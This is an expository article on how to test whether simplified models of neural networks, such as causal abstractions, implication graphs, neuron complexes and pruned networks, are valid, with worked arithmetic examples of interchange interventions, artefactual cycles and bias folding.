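# Validity of simplified models of neural networks and how to test them

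## What a simplified model of a network is, and what makes it valid

A simplified model of a neural network is a smaller object that a person or program inspects in place of the trained network, which is called the original network. People use simplified models because the original network is usually too large for anyone to read and often too large for a program to check. A simplified model can be a set of logical rules, a causal diagram, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed list of states that moves between them as it reads symbols), a pruned network that keeps only some of the connections, or a circuit (the subset of components to which researchers attribute one behaviour).

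A simplified model is useful only if conclusions about it also hold for the original network. Matching the network's answers on a test set does not guarantee this, because the two can reach the same answers by different steps. Finding such a difference requires examining the steps as well as the answers.

A neural network consists of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the products plus a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in a feedforward network each layer feeds only later layers, so a single pass leads from input to output. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward by feeding its activations back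 into itself at the next step.

### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables with a fixed rule for each, which computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides one of the rules: it sets an internal variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the computation run on. A neural network fits this definition without any idealisation, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, spell out. Every neuron is a variable, and its rule is the formula that training has left behind, for instance

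h = ReLU(0.8·x₁ − 0.3·x₂ + 0.1).

To intervene on h, we replace the line that defines h with h = 2 and compute everything downstream as before. An arrow runs from x₁ to h if some change in x₁ changes h while all other variables are held fixed. For a recurrent network, the model contains one copy of each neuron per time step, and the arrows point only forward in time.

In economics or neuroscience, a causal model is a guess about a system that nobody can observe completely. Researchers can measure and manipulate every variable in a neural network exactly, as often as they like, so experiments can refute a claim about its internal structure outright. The full causal model of the network is true, but a human reader learns nothing from it. A simplified model is a second causal model with fewer variables, or something that can be rewritten as one.

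### How a network shrinks

There are two ways to delete a neuron. One is to substitute its formula into the neurons that receive its output, so that its inputs act on them directly and the computation stays the same. This is called marginalisation. The other is to replace the neuron with a constant, such as zero, which removes its effects, or its average activation. Merging replaces two neurons that behave alike with one that takes over the outgoing connections of both. Grouping leaves the computation unchanged and treats a set of neurons as a single variable whose value is the list of all their activations. Projection keeps a few directions in the space of activations, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and discards the rest.

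However complicated the translation from neurons to high-level variables, Geiger and colleagues prove that it breaks down into three steps: drop some neurons, group the others, and count different values of a group as the same value. They illustrate this with a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers. It has three hidden neurons,

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

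and its output is half their sum. On the input (1, 2) the three activations are 0, 1 and 3, and the output is 2. Substituting y₃ away costs nothing, and neither does grouping y₁ with y₂. The last step reduces that pair of numbers to a single bit B, which is 1 if x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The simplified model then returns x₁ if B is 1 and x₂ otherwise. It is right on every input.

If we intervene on the network by running it on (1, 2) with y₁ and y₂ set to 3 and 0, their activations on the input (4, 1), the output is half of 3 + 0 + 3, which is 3. In the simplified model, the same change sets B to 1, so the output is x₁, which is 1. The paper presents this final model as an exact abstraction of the network, but by this arithmetic it is not, because B records only which number is larger and the output neuron uses the difference between them.

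Merging values is safe only when the merged values have the same effects on everything downstream. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, likewise warn against replacing three variables with their sum when settings with equal sums lead to different outcomes. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, recount an example from medicine. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but higher cholesterol lowered the risk in some of their diet experiments and raised it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the heart. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but change the risk in opposite directions, so a causal model that includes only the total can't correctly predict the effects of both.

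### Causal abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this into a formal condition, and Beckers and Halpern tightened it. The condition needs an alignment map, a function τ that translates internal states of the original network into values of the simplified model's variables. It also needs a matching translation ω that sends interventions on neurons to interventions on those variables. Write N(u, i) for the activations that result when the network N receives input u under intervention i, and H for the simplified model. Then H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every input and every intervention under consideration,

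τ(N(u, i)) = H(τ(u), ω(i)).

The left side is the result of intervening in the network, letting it run and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating first and then intervening in the simplified model. The two results must be equal. Agreement on outputs is the special case in which i does nothing and we compare only the last variable.

For neural networks, researchers mostly use constructive abstraction. It sorts the neurons into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the simplified model, plus a leftover group that the simplified model ignores. Even when every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, the dependencies between groups can be sparse and readable, so the simplified model may have far fewer arrows than the network. Beckers and Halpern also define a strong form, which requires every possible intervention on the simplified model to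 have a counterpart in the network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the strong form as standard, on the grounds that someone who can perform all these interventions can identify the entire causal model.

The condition is hard to check on a real network because a group of neurons can take infinitely many combinations of values. Most of these never occur on any input, so the alignment map may have no translation for them. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only activations that the network produces on some input. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the chosen group, then runs the network on another input, the base, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. The experimenter makes the same swap for the corresponding variable of the simplified model and compares the two outputs. Interchange-intervention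 accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree.

### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with a network that takes three whole numbers a, b and c from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b and then adds c, as a person might.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the simplified model computes S = 3 and outputs 6 on the base, and computes S = 9 and outputs 15 on the source. Swapping S from the source into the base changes the base's output to 9 + 3 = 12. To run the same test on the network, a researcher picks a location that might hold S, records its activations on (4, 5, 6), inserts them while the network processes (1, 2, 3), and reads the output. If the location holds a + b and the network uses it, the output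 is 12, and the analogous prediction holds for each of the million ordered pairs of inputs. A location that passes the test for every pair plays the role of S. If another location does the same for c, the hypothesis is a constructive abstraction of the network.

Suppose instead that the network computes T = b + c in one hidden neuron, keeps a copy of a in another, and adds the two. All thousand ordinary outputs still agree with the hypothesis, so no test on outputs alone can distinguish this network from the hypothesized one. Swapping hidden values can, but not with the pair above. Inserting T = 11 from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3) gives 1 + 11 = 12, the same number the hypothesis predicts. In general, the hypothesis predicts a′ + b′ + c, where primes mark source values, and swapping T gives a + b′ + c′. These are equal whenever a and c change by the same amount from base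 to source, and here both rise by 3.

A second pair, from an introductory post by the Stanford AI Lab, distinguishes them. With (1, 3, 5) as the base and the same source, the hypothesis predicts 9 + 5 = 14, but swapping T gives 1 + 11 = 12. The table shows the result of each possible swap inside this network and the share of all million pairs on which the result matches the hypothesis.

| Swapped from source into base | Base (1, 2, 3) | Base (1, 3, 5) | Matches over all pairs |
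|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the hypothesis (swap S) | 12 | 14 | |
| T = b + c | 12 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Copy of a | 9 | 12 | 10% |
| Both | 15 | 15 | 10% |
| Nothing | 6 | 9 | 6.7% |

No part of the network passes the test. Swapping T does no better than leaving the network alone, and although the simplified model matched the network's outputs perfectly, its IIA is at most 10 per cent. A tester would choose the base (1, 3, 5) because the two models might disagree on it. Random pairs would have worked as well here because the disagreement is so common, but other disagreements can be rarer.

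No other alignment map would make the hypothesis valid either. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) produce the same hidden activations, 0 for the copy of a and 1 for T. But S is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second, so no function of the hidden activations can compute S. Geiger and colleagues give the general rule in their 2025 paper. An abstraction fails for a given alignment if two inputs produce the same activations in a group of neurons but different values of the variable that group is supposed to represent.

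### Swaps in trained networks

If a task is small enough, one can try every swap. In the 2025 paper, a network decides whether two pairs of shapes match, meaning that the shapes are the same within both pairs or different within both. With three shapes in four positions, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 with two. The paper supplies code to check a handcrafted network on all of them.

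Trained language models don't allow anything this complete. The 2021 study tested networks on deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither, using artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations. The simplified model was a tree that works out the relation between matching phrases and combines these relations step by step. BERT, a pretrained transformer, scored 88.5 per cent on the test set after further training, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 46.3 per cent. For each node of the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly, ran swaps for all one million ordered pairs, and searched for the largest subset in which every swap succeeded in both directions. For almost all nodes, they found sizeable subsets in BERT and much smaller ones in the LSTM.

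This is decent evidence that BERT does something tree-like and the LSTM mostly does not, but it is weaker evidence that the tree is a valid model. The researchers picked each subset because the swaps worked on it, and their procedure gives no way to predict whether a new sentence belongs to it. They also required only one pair in each subset on which the swap changes the correct answer, so much of the agreement may come from pairs where the answer stays the same and agreement is easy.

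The same experiments show why reading information out of a network cannot replace intervening on it. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from activations, could predict the relation between the two object phrases at nearly every location examined in BERT, but swaps had the predicted effect on the answer at only a few locations.

IIA compares only final outputs, so a simplified model can score highly even when its intermediate variables are wrong. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the network and the simplified model into the same number of steps and set four conditions, each of which must hold on all but a small share ε of inputs. First, the network's translated activations after each step must match the values the simplified model computes on its own. Second, each step of the simplified model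 must also match the network when it starts from the network's translated activations. Third, replacing any one step of the network with the simplified model's version must leave the output unchanged. Fourth, the same must be true when all steps up to a given point are replaced. Testing each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 1 per cent of inputs can together fail on 10 per cent, and a hundred such steps can together fail on every input.

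Tests can also miss the neurons that a simplified model leaves out. A model that ignores half the network implies that this half does not matter, and a test that touches only the other half cannot check this. If the adding network had another neuron that stayed at zero on all thousand inputs but fed into the output, no swap would reveal it, because every swap would insert another zero. Setting it to 5 by hand would change the sum. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures of validity on ten systems with agreed correct explanations. They broke either the system or the explanation on purpose and recorded which measures detected the change. Measures based on outputs, on sensitivity to inputs or on shared information did not reliably distinguish valid explanations from broken ones. Only causal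 measures did, and only when they included interventions on the variables that the explanation leaves out. The systems were simulated and their alignment maps were built by hand, which is the easy case. When researchers train the alignment map as well, a flexible map can produce agreement for a variable that the network does not use.

### Missing behaviour, artefacts and approximation

A simplified model can fail by lacking behaviour that the original network has (missing behaviour) or by having behaviour or structure that the network lacks (an artefact). If the model returns one answer per input, each wrong answer is both missing behaviour and an artefact. When the model is meant to capture a range of possibilities, such as the states a system can reach or the sequences it can produce, it can reproduce everything the network does and still contain artefacts.

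Beckers and Halpern give a clear example of an artefact. They add a switch to an arbitrary causal model, where the switch influences every other variable. The variables behave as before when the switch is on, and can behave in any way at all when it is off. If the translation always sets the switch to on, the enlarged model agrees with the original under every intervention that the original allows, even though its behaviour with the switch off has no counterpart in the original. To exclude such models, they require the alignment map to be surjective, which means that every state of the simplified model must be the translation of some state of the network.

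Few simplified models of trained networks satisfy the exact condition, so in practice validity is a matter of degree. In another example from the 2025 paper, the original network adds two whole numbers, and the simplified model rounds each down to a multiple of ten before adding. For 17 + 15 the network gives 32, which rounds down to 30, but the simplified model gives 20 because it leaves out the carry. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5 and the worst error is 10. Geiger and colleagues let the user choose how to summarise the errors. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses the worst case over interventions. An average suits someone who wants to know how the network usually works, but the worst case is the relevant number for a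 safety claim, and a random sample can easily miss it.

The rounding model makes no error on multiples of ten. Validity is always relative to a set of inputs and a set of interventions, so a claim that omits either is incomplete. Beckers and Halpern show that with a single input and no interventions, two unrelated causal models each count as an exact transformation of the other under the older definition. The fewer the inputs and interventions, the less the test constrains the simplified model. A restriction can still be reasonable. A model of an election that records only vote totals for three groups of voters is accurate about the effect of advertisements, though it cannot predict what happens if one particular voter changes sides. A restriction becomes harmful when someone tests a model under narrow conditions and then uses it under wider ones, for instance on inputs that are out of distribution,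 meaning unlike those on which the network was trained or the simplified model was fitted.

Cycles are among the most common artefacts, and the word has three meanings. In a causal graph, a cycle is a chain of arrows from a variable back to itself, so the variables in it help determine one another. In a system that runs over time, such as a recurrent network, a cycle is a sequence of states that repeats forever once the system enters it. In a finite automaton, a cycle is a chain of transitions from a state back to itself, which lets the automaton read inputs of any length. Any of these cycles is spurious if nothing in the original network corresponds to it.

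Grouping variables can by itself create a cycle of arrows. Suppose neuron A at one time step influences neuron B at the next, and B influences A at the step after that. Every arrow points forward in time, but if we group the copies of A into one variable and the copies of B into another, the graph has an arrow from A to B and another from B to A. Geiger and colleagues get the same result with bubble sort, a procedure that sorts a list by passing over it repeatedly and swapping neighbours. Once they group the successive contents of each position, every position depends on every other. These arrows correctly summarize influence across many steps, but it would be wrong to read them as showing that the variables determine each other at a single moment.

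## Logical rules between neurons, and arrows that run in both directions

In a feedforward network, signals travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so no neuron can influence itself through other neurons. A graph extracted from such a network can still contain cycles, because its arrows don't have to represent signals. An arrow may mean only that one neuron is active whenever another is, or that two neurons change together when the input changes.

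### If-then rules between neurons

Hu and Tian (2022), in *Neuron Dependency Graphs*, replace a trained classifier with a graph of if-then rules. They reduce each neuron's activation on a given input to a truth value, active or inactive, and treat each class the network can predict in the same way. Then they search the training data for pairs of statements where the second is nearly always true when the first is. For example, "neuron 28 is active" approximately implies "neuron 31 is active" if neuron 31 is active on almost every training input that activates neuron 28. In the graph, each statement is a node and each approximate implication is an arrow.

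Neurons 28 and 31 belong to a convolutional network, a type used for images, that sorts handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into odd and even. Its graph also has an arrow from the prediction "even" to the statement that neuron 26 is inactive. Hu and Tian drew further graphs for a convolutional network that recognises individual digits and for DistilRoBERTa, a small transformer, trained on AllNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for the entailment task. They also tested networks for programming code. The graphs show which neurons are sufficient for a class (their activity implies it) and which are necessary (the class implies their activity).

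Across all these networks, Hu and Tian report that implications extracted from the training set hold with high accuracy on the test set, so they are not accidents of the training sample. But a chain of accurate arrows can still give a wrong prediction. Suppose neuron q is active on 1,000 test inputs, neuron p on ten of these and nowhere else, and neuron r on the remaining 990. Then p implies q without exception and q implies r 99 per cent of the time. Someone following the arrows would expect r to be active whenever p is, but the two are never active together. A random sample contains few inputs that activate p, so a tester has to deliberately include them when checking the chain.

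Some arrows also carry almost no information. If an arrow requires 95 per cent agreement, a neuron that is active on 99 per cent of inputs receives an arrow from every neuron that is active on at least a fifth of inputs, regardless of what either neuron responds to.

### Why an implication is not a cause

The arrow from "even" to neuron 26 runs from the network's output back into its interior. It means that if the prediction is "even", neuron 26 is inactive. We can also write the rule as "if neuron 26 is active, the prediction is not 'even'", and then the arrow follows the flow of signals. The two forms are logically equivalent when the rule has no exceptions, so the arrow's direction doesn't show which one influences the other.

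*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) gives the example "If I were in Berlin, I would be in Germany", which is true but does not describe a cause and its effect. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred with C and would not have occurred without it. The Berlin sentence fails the second condition, because someone who is not in Berlin could still be in Germany, in Munich for example. Two neurons that imply each other appear to meet both conditions, because each is active exactly when the other is. Observing the network on ordinary inputs cannot settle whether they do, because that depends on what would happen to one neuron if the other were different.

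Take a single input x and three neurons,

u = ReLU(x) and v = ReLU(2x) in layer 1, k = ReLU(u) in layer 2.

All three neurons are active when x is positive and inactive otherwise. Each implies the other two, so the graph has six arrows and several cycles, and no input contradicts it. An input of x = −1 leaves all three at zero, and we can then switch on one neuron at a time by hand.

| Intervention at x = −1 | u | v | k | Prediction if arrows are causes |
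|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | all inactive |
| Set u to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | all active |
| Set v to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | all active |
| Set k to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | all active |

Only the arrow from u to k corresponds to a signal. The other five are artefacts if they are read as causes, and so is every cycle in the graph. Merging statements that imply each other into one node would remove the cycles from the drawing, but switching on v would still leave u and k at zero.

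Implications can hold even between neurons that cannot send each other signals. Hu and Tian found them between neurons of two independently trained networks, and these rules also held on the test set. *Neural Dependencies Emerging from Learning Massive Categories* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result for the scores that large image classifiers assign to each category. The score for one category can be a weighted sum of the scores for a few others, even when those others come from a separately trained model with a different architecture. The two models' internal values are statistically dependent because both models have learned to sort the same kinds of images.

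Hu and Tian also treat the graph as a structural causal model and conclude that it is a causal abstraction of the network, in the sense used by Geiger and colleagues (2021). Their evidence is an experiment in which they try to make the network predict a chosen class, such as the digit 2. They find the neurons that are sufficient for that class, then the neurons that are necessary for those, and activate all the neurons in this second group. They report that the network then predicts the chosen class.

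This is good evidence that the graph can locate a set of neurons that controls a decision. It is much weaker evidence for the individual arrows, because the experiment activates many neurons together. In the example above, switching on u and v together activates k, as the graph predicts, although v contributes nothing. The procedure also assumes that activating necessary neurons can produce the class, which the arrows do not imply. An arrow from a sufficient neuron s to a necessary neuron n means that n is active whenever s is, but activating n need not activate s or produce the class. Hu and Tian's success suggests that the necessary neurons are enough when they act together, but this is an additional fact about the network. Testing the individual arrows would require changing one neuron at a time and checking every neuron its arrows lead to.

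Cycles of implications also cause a formal problem. If the rule for u is "active when v is active" and the rule for v is "active when u is active", the rules are consistent with both neurons being on and with both being off. A feedforward network produces exactly one set of activations for each input, so a simplified model with such a cycle needs another rule to select one of the solutions.

### Cycles made by grouping

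Grouping neurons can create cycles within a feedforward network as well as across time steps, even when every arrow between individual neurons stands for a real signal. Suppose neurons A and C are in layer 1, neurons B and D are in layer 2, A feeds B, and C feeds D. If we group A with D and B with C, then {A, D} points to {B, C} because A feeds B, and {B, C} points back because C feeds D, so the graph of the groups has a cycle even though the network has none. Grouping by layer, into {A, C} and {B, D}, gives a single arrow from the first group to the second. Grouping neurons by what they respond to can easily produce groups that cross layers, since neurons in different layers may respond to the same feature.

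The cycle does no damage as long as each group keeps the full list of its activations. A and C get their values from the input, B and D follow, and no signal returns to where it started. Trouble begins when the simplified model summarises a group by a single number. Suppose that

A = x₁, C = x₂, B = A/2, D = C/2,

with positive inputs, and that the model keeps only the sums X = A + D and Y = B + C. When both inputs are 1, both sums are 1.5. A researcher now measures each arrow separately. Raising A by 1 raises Y by a half, and raising C by 1 raises X by a half, which suggests the model

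X = x₁ + Y/2, Y = x₂ + X/2.

For inputs of 1, the solution of these equations is X = Y = 2. The model passes half of X to Y, half of that back to X, and so on without end, whereas in the network the signal from A stops at B. The model cannot represent this because Y combines B, which receives the signal, with C, which sends one. Raising x₁ by 1 therefore increases X by 4/3 and Y by 2/3 in the model, but by 1 and 0.5 in the network. If B and D were exact copies of A and C, the same procedure would give X = 1 + Y and Y = 1 + X, which have no solution.

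Work on clustered causal graphs, in which each node is a cluster of variables, usually excludes such groupings from the start. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) learn causal models over clusters from data, for example by combining consumer spending, investment, government spending, imports and exports into gross domestic product. They call a clustering admissible if no chain of arrows between variables leaves a cluster and returns to it. They then restate this condition as a requirement that the clusters can be ordered so that arrows only run forwards.

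The four neurons above show that these two formulations are not equivalent. No chain leaves {A, D} and returns, because the signal from A ends at B and the signal into D comes from C. The same is true of {B, C}. But the clusters have no valid ordering, since each would have to come before the other. The ban on returning chains catches a different case, in which A feeds B and B feeds D, so a signal leaves {A, D} and comes back. Only the ordering guarantees that the clustered graph has no cycles, so it is the condition to check. Clusters that stay within a layer always satisfy it.

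*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (2021) extracts features from each layer, divides their values into intervals, and estimates how the intervals in one layer affect the probabilities of those in the next. Cycles cannot arise because the edges run only from one layer to the next. However, the probabilities describe the network only on a particular test sample.

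In *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) drop the ordering requirement and allow any clustering. They draw an arrow from one cluster to another whenever some variable in the first has an arrow to some variable in the second. The graph of clusters can have cycles, but the graph of the underlying variables must still be acyclic. They read the cluster graph as describing every acyclic graph that would produce the same arrows between clusters, and they give a recipe for constructing a standard one. For clusters {A, D} and {B, C} that point at each other, the recipe gives exactly the arrows A → B and C → D.

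With this reading, a cycle no longer implies feedback, and one can still reason about interventions. Judea Pearl's causal calculus has rules for working out the effects of interventions from a causal graph. For each rule, Yvernes and colleagues supply a test on the clustered graph. If the test succeeds, the rule is valid in every compatible graph, and if it fails, the rule breaks down in at least one of them. Some conclusions that are true of the actual system therefore can't be drawn from the clustered graph, because they fail in another system with the same clustered graph. An economist who doesn't know the underlying graph may have to accept this, but someone who studies a neural network can look up the connections between individual neurons.

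In their framework, a clustered graph is valid only if every cycle includes a cluster with more than one member, because an acyclic graph cannot produce a cycle made only of single-member clusters. Grouping therefore cannot explain arrows in both directions between two individual neurons in a graph extracted from a feedforward network. At least one of those arrows must mean something other than direct influence.

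### Silencing a neuron by moving the input

Such two-way arrows appear in a method that uses causal experiments instead of implications. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tries to find groups of neurons that represent a feature together, which a graph with arrows between pairs can miss. His simplified model, a directed simplicial complex, contains arrows between pairs of neurons and larger ordered groups, called simplices, in which all neurons except the last jointly affect the last. A larger group can be added only if all the smaller ordered groups within it are already in the complex.

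Bleher avoids the obvious experiment of setting a neuron to zero and seeing what changes, for two reasons. First, this can create a combination of activations that no input produces, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal operation. Second, such interventions would link each neuron to everything downstream, which would only reproduce the network's wiring. Interchange interventions reduce the first problem but do not eliminate it, because the inserted activations and the rest of the network may still form a combination that no single input produces.

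Bleher instead silences a neuron by changing the input. Starting from a real input, he computes the smallest shift that lowers the chosen neuron's activation, recomputes all other activations, and repeats this until the neuron reaches zero. To silence several neurons, he lowers them at equal rates as far as the network allows. The network produces every state along the way on some input. The complex receives a link to another neuron if that neuron changes by more than a set margin across the input set and the change remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of links tested. He also labels each link with how much of the suppression was needed before the effect became significant and stayed so.

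He tried the method on networks that sort points in the plane into the four quadrants. In one handcrafted network, four first-layer neurons detect positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y, and each of four second-layer neurons responds to one quadrant. For each quadrant, the complex has ten arrows. The four that need the least suppression run in both directions between the quadrant's class neuron and the two first-layer neurons that detect the signs of x and y in that quadrant.

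A smaller network shows where the backward arrows come from. Let p = ReLU(x) feed q = ReLU(p − 1), and start at x = 3, where p is 3 and q is 2. If we set q to zero directly, p stays at 3 because q comes later in the computation. If we can change only the input, we have to lower x from 3 to 1 to silence q, which also lowers p to 1. This creates a link from q to p. Silencing p requires lowering x to 0, which also silences q, so there is a link from p to q as well. Signals pass only from p to q, but links appear in both directions because the experiment changes x, which affects both neurons.

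Bleher presents the procedure as an instance of Pearl's account of counterfactuals, in which one infers the background conditions from what happened, changes a variable, and works out the consequences. In the standard version, which Xia and Bareinboim also use, the change is an ordinary intervention, so the background conditions stay fixed and nothing upstream of the variable can change. Bleher keeps all the rules and instead changes the background conditions, which here are the input. Both procedures answer "what if q had been inactive?", but Bleher's works out what the network would have been doing on a nearby input where q is inactive, and the answer includes changes to q's own causes.

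The two-way arrows therefore accurately record which neurons change together, but they are artefacts if read as signals. Bleher himself describes a complex as the network's functional response to a distribution of inputs. He also compared his arrows with the connections kept by four variants of existing circuit-finding methods, which keep only connections that matter for a behaviour. In 26 of 32 comparisons, these methods kept every arrow that corresponds to a direct connection. But in the network with the four sign detectors, only 40 per cent of the arrows correspond to direct connections. The other 60 per cent have no counterpart in a circuit, so this agreement cannot confirm them.

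The complex also misses a joint effect that Bleher built into the network, although he designed the method to find such effects. The class neuron for the upper right quadrant works as an AND gate that combines the detectors for positive x and positive y. Silencing one detector need not affect the other, so there is no arrow between them, and the procedure never tests the two together. A larger simplex doesn't prove that its neurons act jointly, because the test checks only whether silencing them together has an effect, and doesn't compare this with the effect of silencing each one alone.

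### The same method on an untrained network

Bleher found much larger complexes in trained networks than in handcrafted ones, with up to 365 simplices (counting single neurons) against at most 23. But networks with random weights and no training gave complexes of comparable size, so size alone does not show that training created a rich structure of cooperating neurons. In the trained network with four neurons in each hidden layer, the complexes for the four quadrants had 24, 220, 132 and 38 simplices. Five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks with the same architecture were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

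The largest groups, with five neurons each, occurred in four of the eight complexes from trained networks and in three of the 24 from untrained ones. This is weak evidence of a difference because there were only two trained networks. Bleher concludes that neither the size of a complex nor the size of its groups shows that the network has learned the structure.

The result is less surprising given that all hidden neurons in these networks compute functions of the same two input coordinates. Moving a point far enough to silence one neuron will usually change several others, whatever the weights are. A handcrafted network is a poor comparison because its designer chose the weights to keep features apart. An untrained network of the same shape is a better one because it shows how much structure the method finds when the network has learned nothing.

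Hu and Tian also made this check but got a different result. They found that implications which hold on new data appear only in trained networks, and do so even when the inputs are random. Their rules therefore reflect training and do not depend entirely on patterns in real images or text. However, an untrained control cannot show that an arrow is causal. Two neurons may learn to detect the same stroke of a digit, so that training produces an implication between them even though neither influences the other. Causal connections can also exist without training, since an untrained network is full of them even though they serve no purpose.

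### When a cycle is legitimate

A cycle in a simplified model is not always a mistake. Geiger and colleagues (2025) note that simplifying a causal model generally creates cycles, even if the original has none, and that a cyclic model can often still be interpreted causally. They cite an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, in which a process runs for many time steps until it settles. The simplified model has one variable for each quantity, instead of one for each quantity at each step.

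The faulty equations from the grouping example are correct for a network of this kind. Let a recurrent network have two neurons that follow

X(t + 1) = 1 + Y(t)/2, Y(t + 1) = 1 + X(t)/2.

Both neurons start at zero, then take the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. If we drop the time steps, we get X = 1 + Y/2 and Y = 1 + X/2, whose solution is X = Y = 2. The cycle now summarises influence that actually passes back and forth. In the feedforward network, the value stopped at 1.5 because a signal had only two layers to cross.

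The cyclic model is valid only for some interventions. If we hold X at zero at every step, Y settles at 1, the same value the cyclic model gives when we set X to zero. If we set X to zero for one step and then release it, both neurons return to 2, but the cyclic model cannot express a temporary change. Anyone who uses such a model therefore needs to specify that its variables are resting values and its interventions are permanent.

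Cyclic equations may also have more than one solution. When Geiger and colleagues simplify bubble sort into a cyclic model, any sorted list satisfies its equations. The model correctly describes the final list as sorted, but predicting the result for a particular list also requires knowing which numbers were in it.

Some networks never settle into a fixed state. For example, a neuron that follows X(t + 1) = ReLU(1 − X(t)) and starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Collapsing the time steps into one variable gives X = ReLU(1 − X), whose only solution is ½, a value the neuron never takes. Before collapsing time steps, a researcher should run the original network from the starting states of interest and check that it settles.

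## Pruning a network into a smaller causal model

Pruning removes neurons or connections from a trained network, usually so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Removing neurons from a feedforward network cannot create a cycle, because the remaining neurons keep their places in the layers. The main risk is that the pruned network loses some of the original's behaviour. This loss is easy to miss in ordinary tests because several neurons often carry the same information, so the network can give the right answer without some of them.

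*Efficient Discovery of Approximate Causal Abstractions via Neural Mechanism Sparsification* (Asiaee, 2026) treats pruning as a way to find causal abstractions. Most work on causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the computation, such as the sum S = a + b in the adding network, and tests whether the network fits it. Asiaee's method, causal mechanism reduction, doesn't need a hypothesis. It ranks the neurons in a layer and replaces the least important ones with something simpler. The resulting smaller network is the simplified model.

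The alignment map copies the activations of the retained neurons and ignores the rest. This map is not trained, so unlike a learned alignment map, it cannot produce agreement by itself. But the smaller network is hardly easier to read than the original. In a typical test on handwritten digits, 256 neurons remain in the pruned layer, and the method does not explain what any of them represents.

### Replacing a neuron and folding it away

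The method replaces a neuron either with a constant or with an affine function of retained neurons, which is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. Let a_j be the activation of neuron j and W_j the list of its outgoing weights, one for each neuron in the next layer. The next layer receives a_jW_j from this neuron, along with the contributions of the other neurons and a list of constants b, called biases. If we fix a_j at c, the contribution is always cW_j. We can then delete the neuron and add its contribution to the biases:

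b′ = b + cW_j.

This step is called bias folding. An affine replacement works similarly. If a_j becomes β + w·a_k, where neuron k stays in the network, then k's outgoing weights change from W_k to W_k + wW_j and the biases change from b to b + βW_j. Folding itself introduces no error, because the smaller network computes exactly what the original would if the removed neurons were set to their replacement values.

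A small network shows how much the choice of neuron matters. Its input x is 0 or 1, equally often. Two hidden neurons both copy the input, so a₁ = a₂ = x, and the output is

z = a₁ + 2a₂ − 1.5.

The network outputs "yes" if z is positive, so it outputs "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. Each hidden neuron has an average activation of ½. Replacing a₁ with ½ changes the bias to −1.5 + ½·1 = −1, which leaves z = 2a₂ − 1. Replacing a₂ instead leaves z = a₁ − 0.5. Both smaller networks give the correct output for both inputs, but interchange interventions on the retained neuron distinguish them. The table gives z in the original network and then in the smaller one.

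| Smaller network | Base 0, source 1 | Base 1, source 0 | IIA over all four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ removed, z = 2a₂ − 1 | 0.5 and 1 | −0.5 and −1 | 100% |
| a₂ removed, z = a₁ − 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 50% |

In the original network, a₂ determines the output whenever a₁ and a₂ support different outputs. This never happens on ordinary inputs, so no test of outputs on those inputs can show that the second smaller network is missing a₂.

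### Choosing which neurons to remove

To choose well, one needs an estimate of the damage that each replacement would do. The obvious measure is the increase in the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Testing every neuron with every possible constant would take too long, so Asiaee uses a second-order approximation. For each of n sample inputs, let δ be the distance from the neuron's activation to the constant c, g the slope of the loss as the activation changes, and h its curvature, which measures how quickly the slope itself changes. The average increase in the loss is approximately

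(1/n) Σ (gδ + ½hδ²).

The constant that minimises this is the curvature-weighted average activation minus the total slope divided by the total curvature. Inputs where the loss curves more sharply with the neuron's activation therefore count for more in the average.

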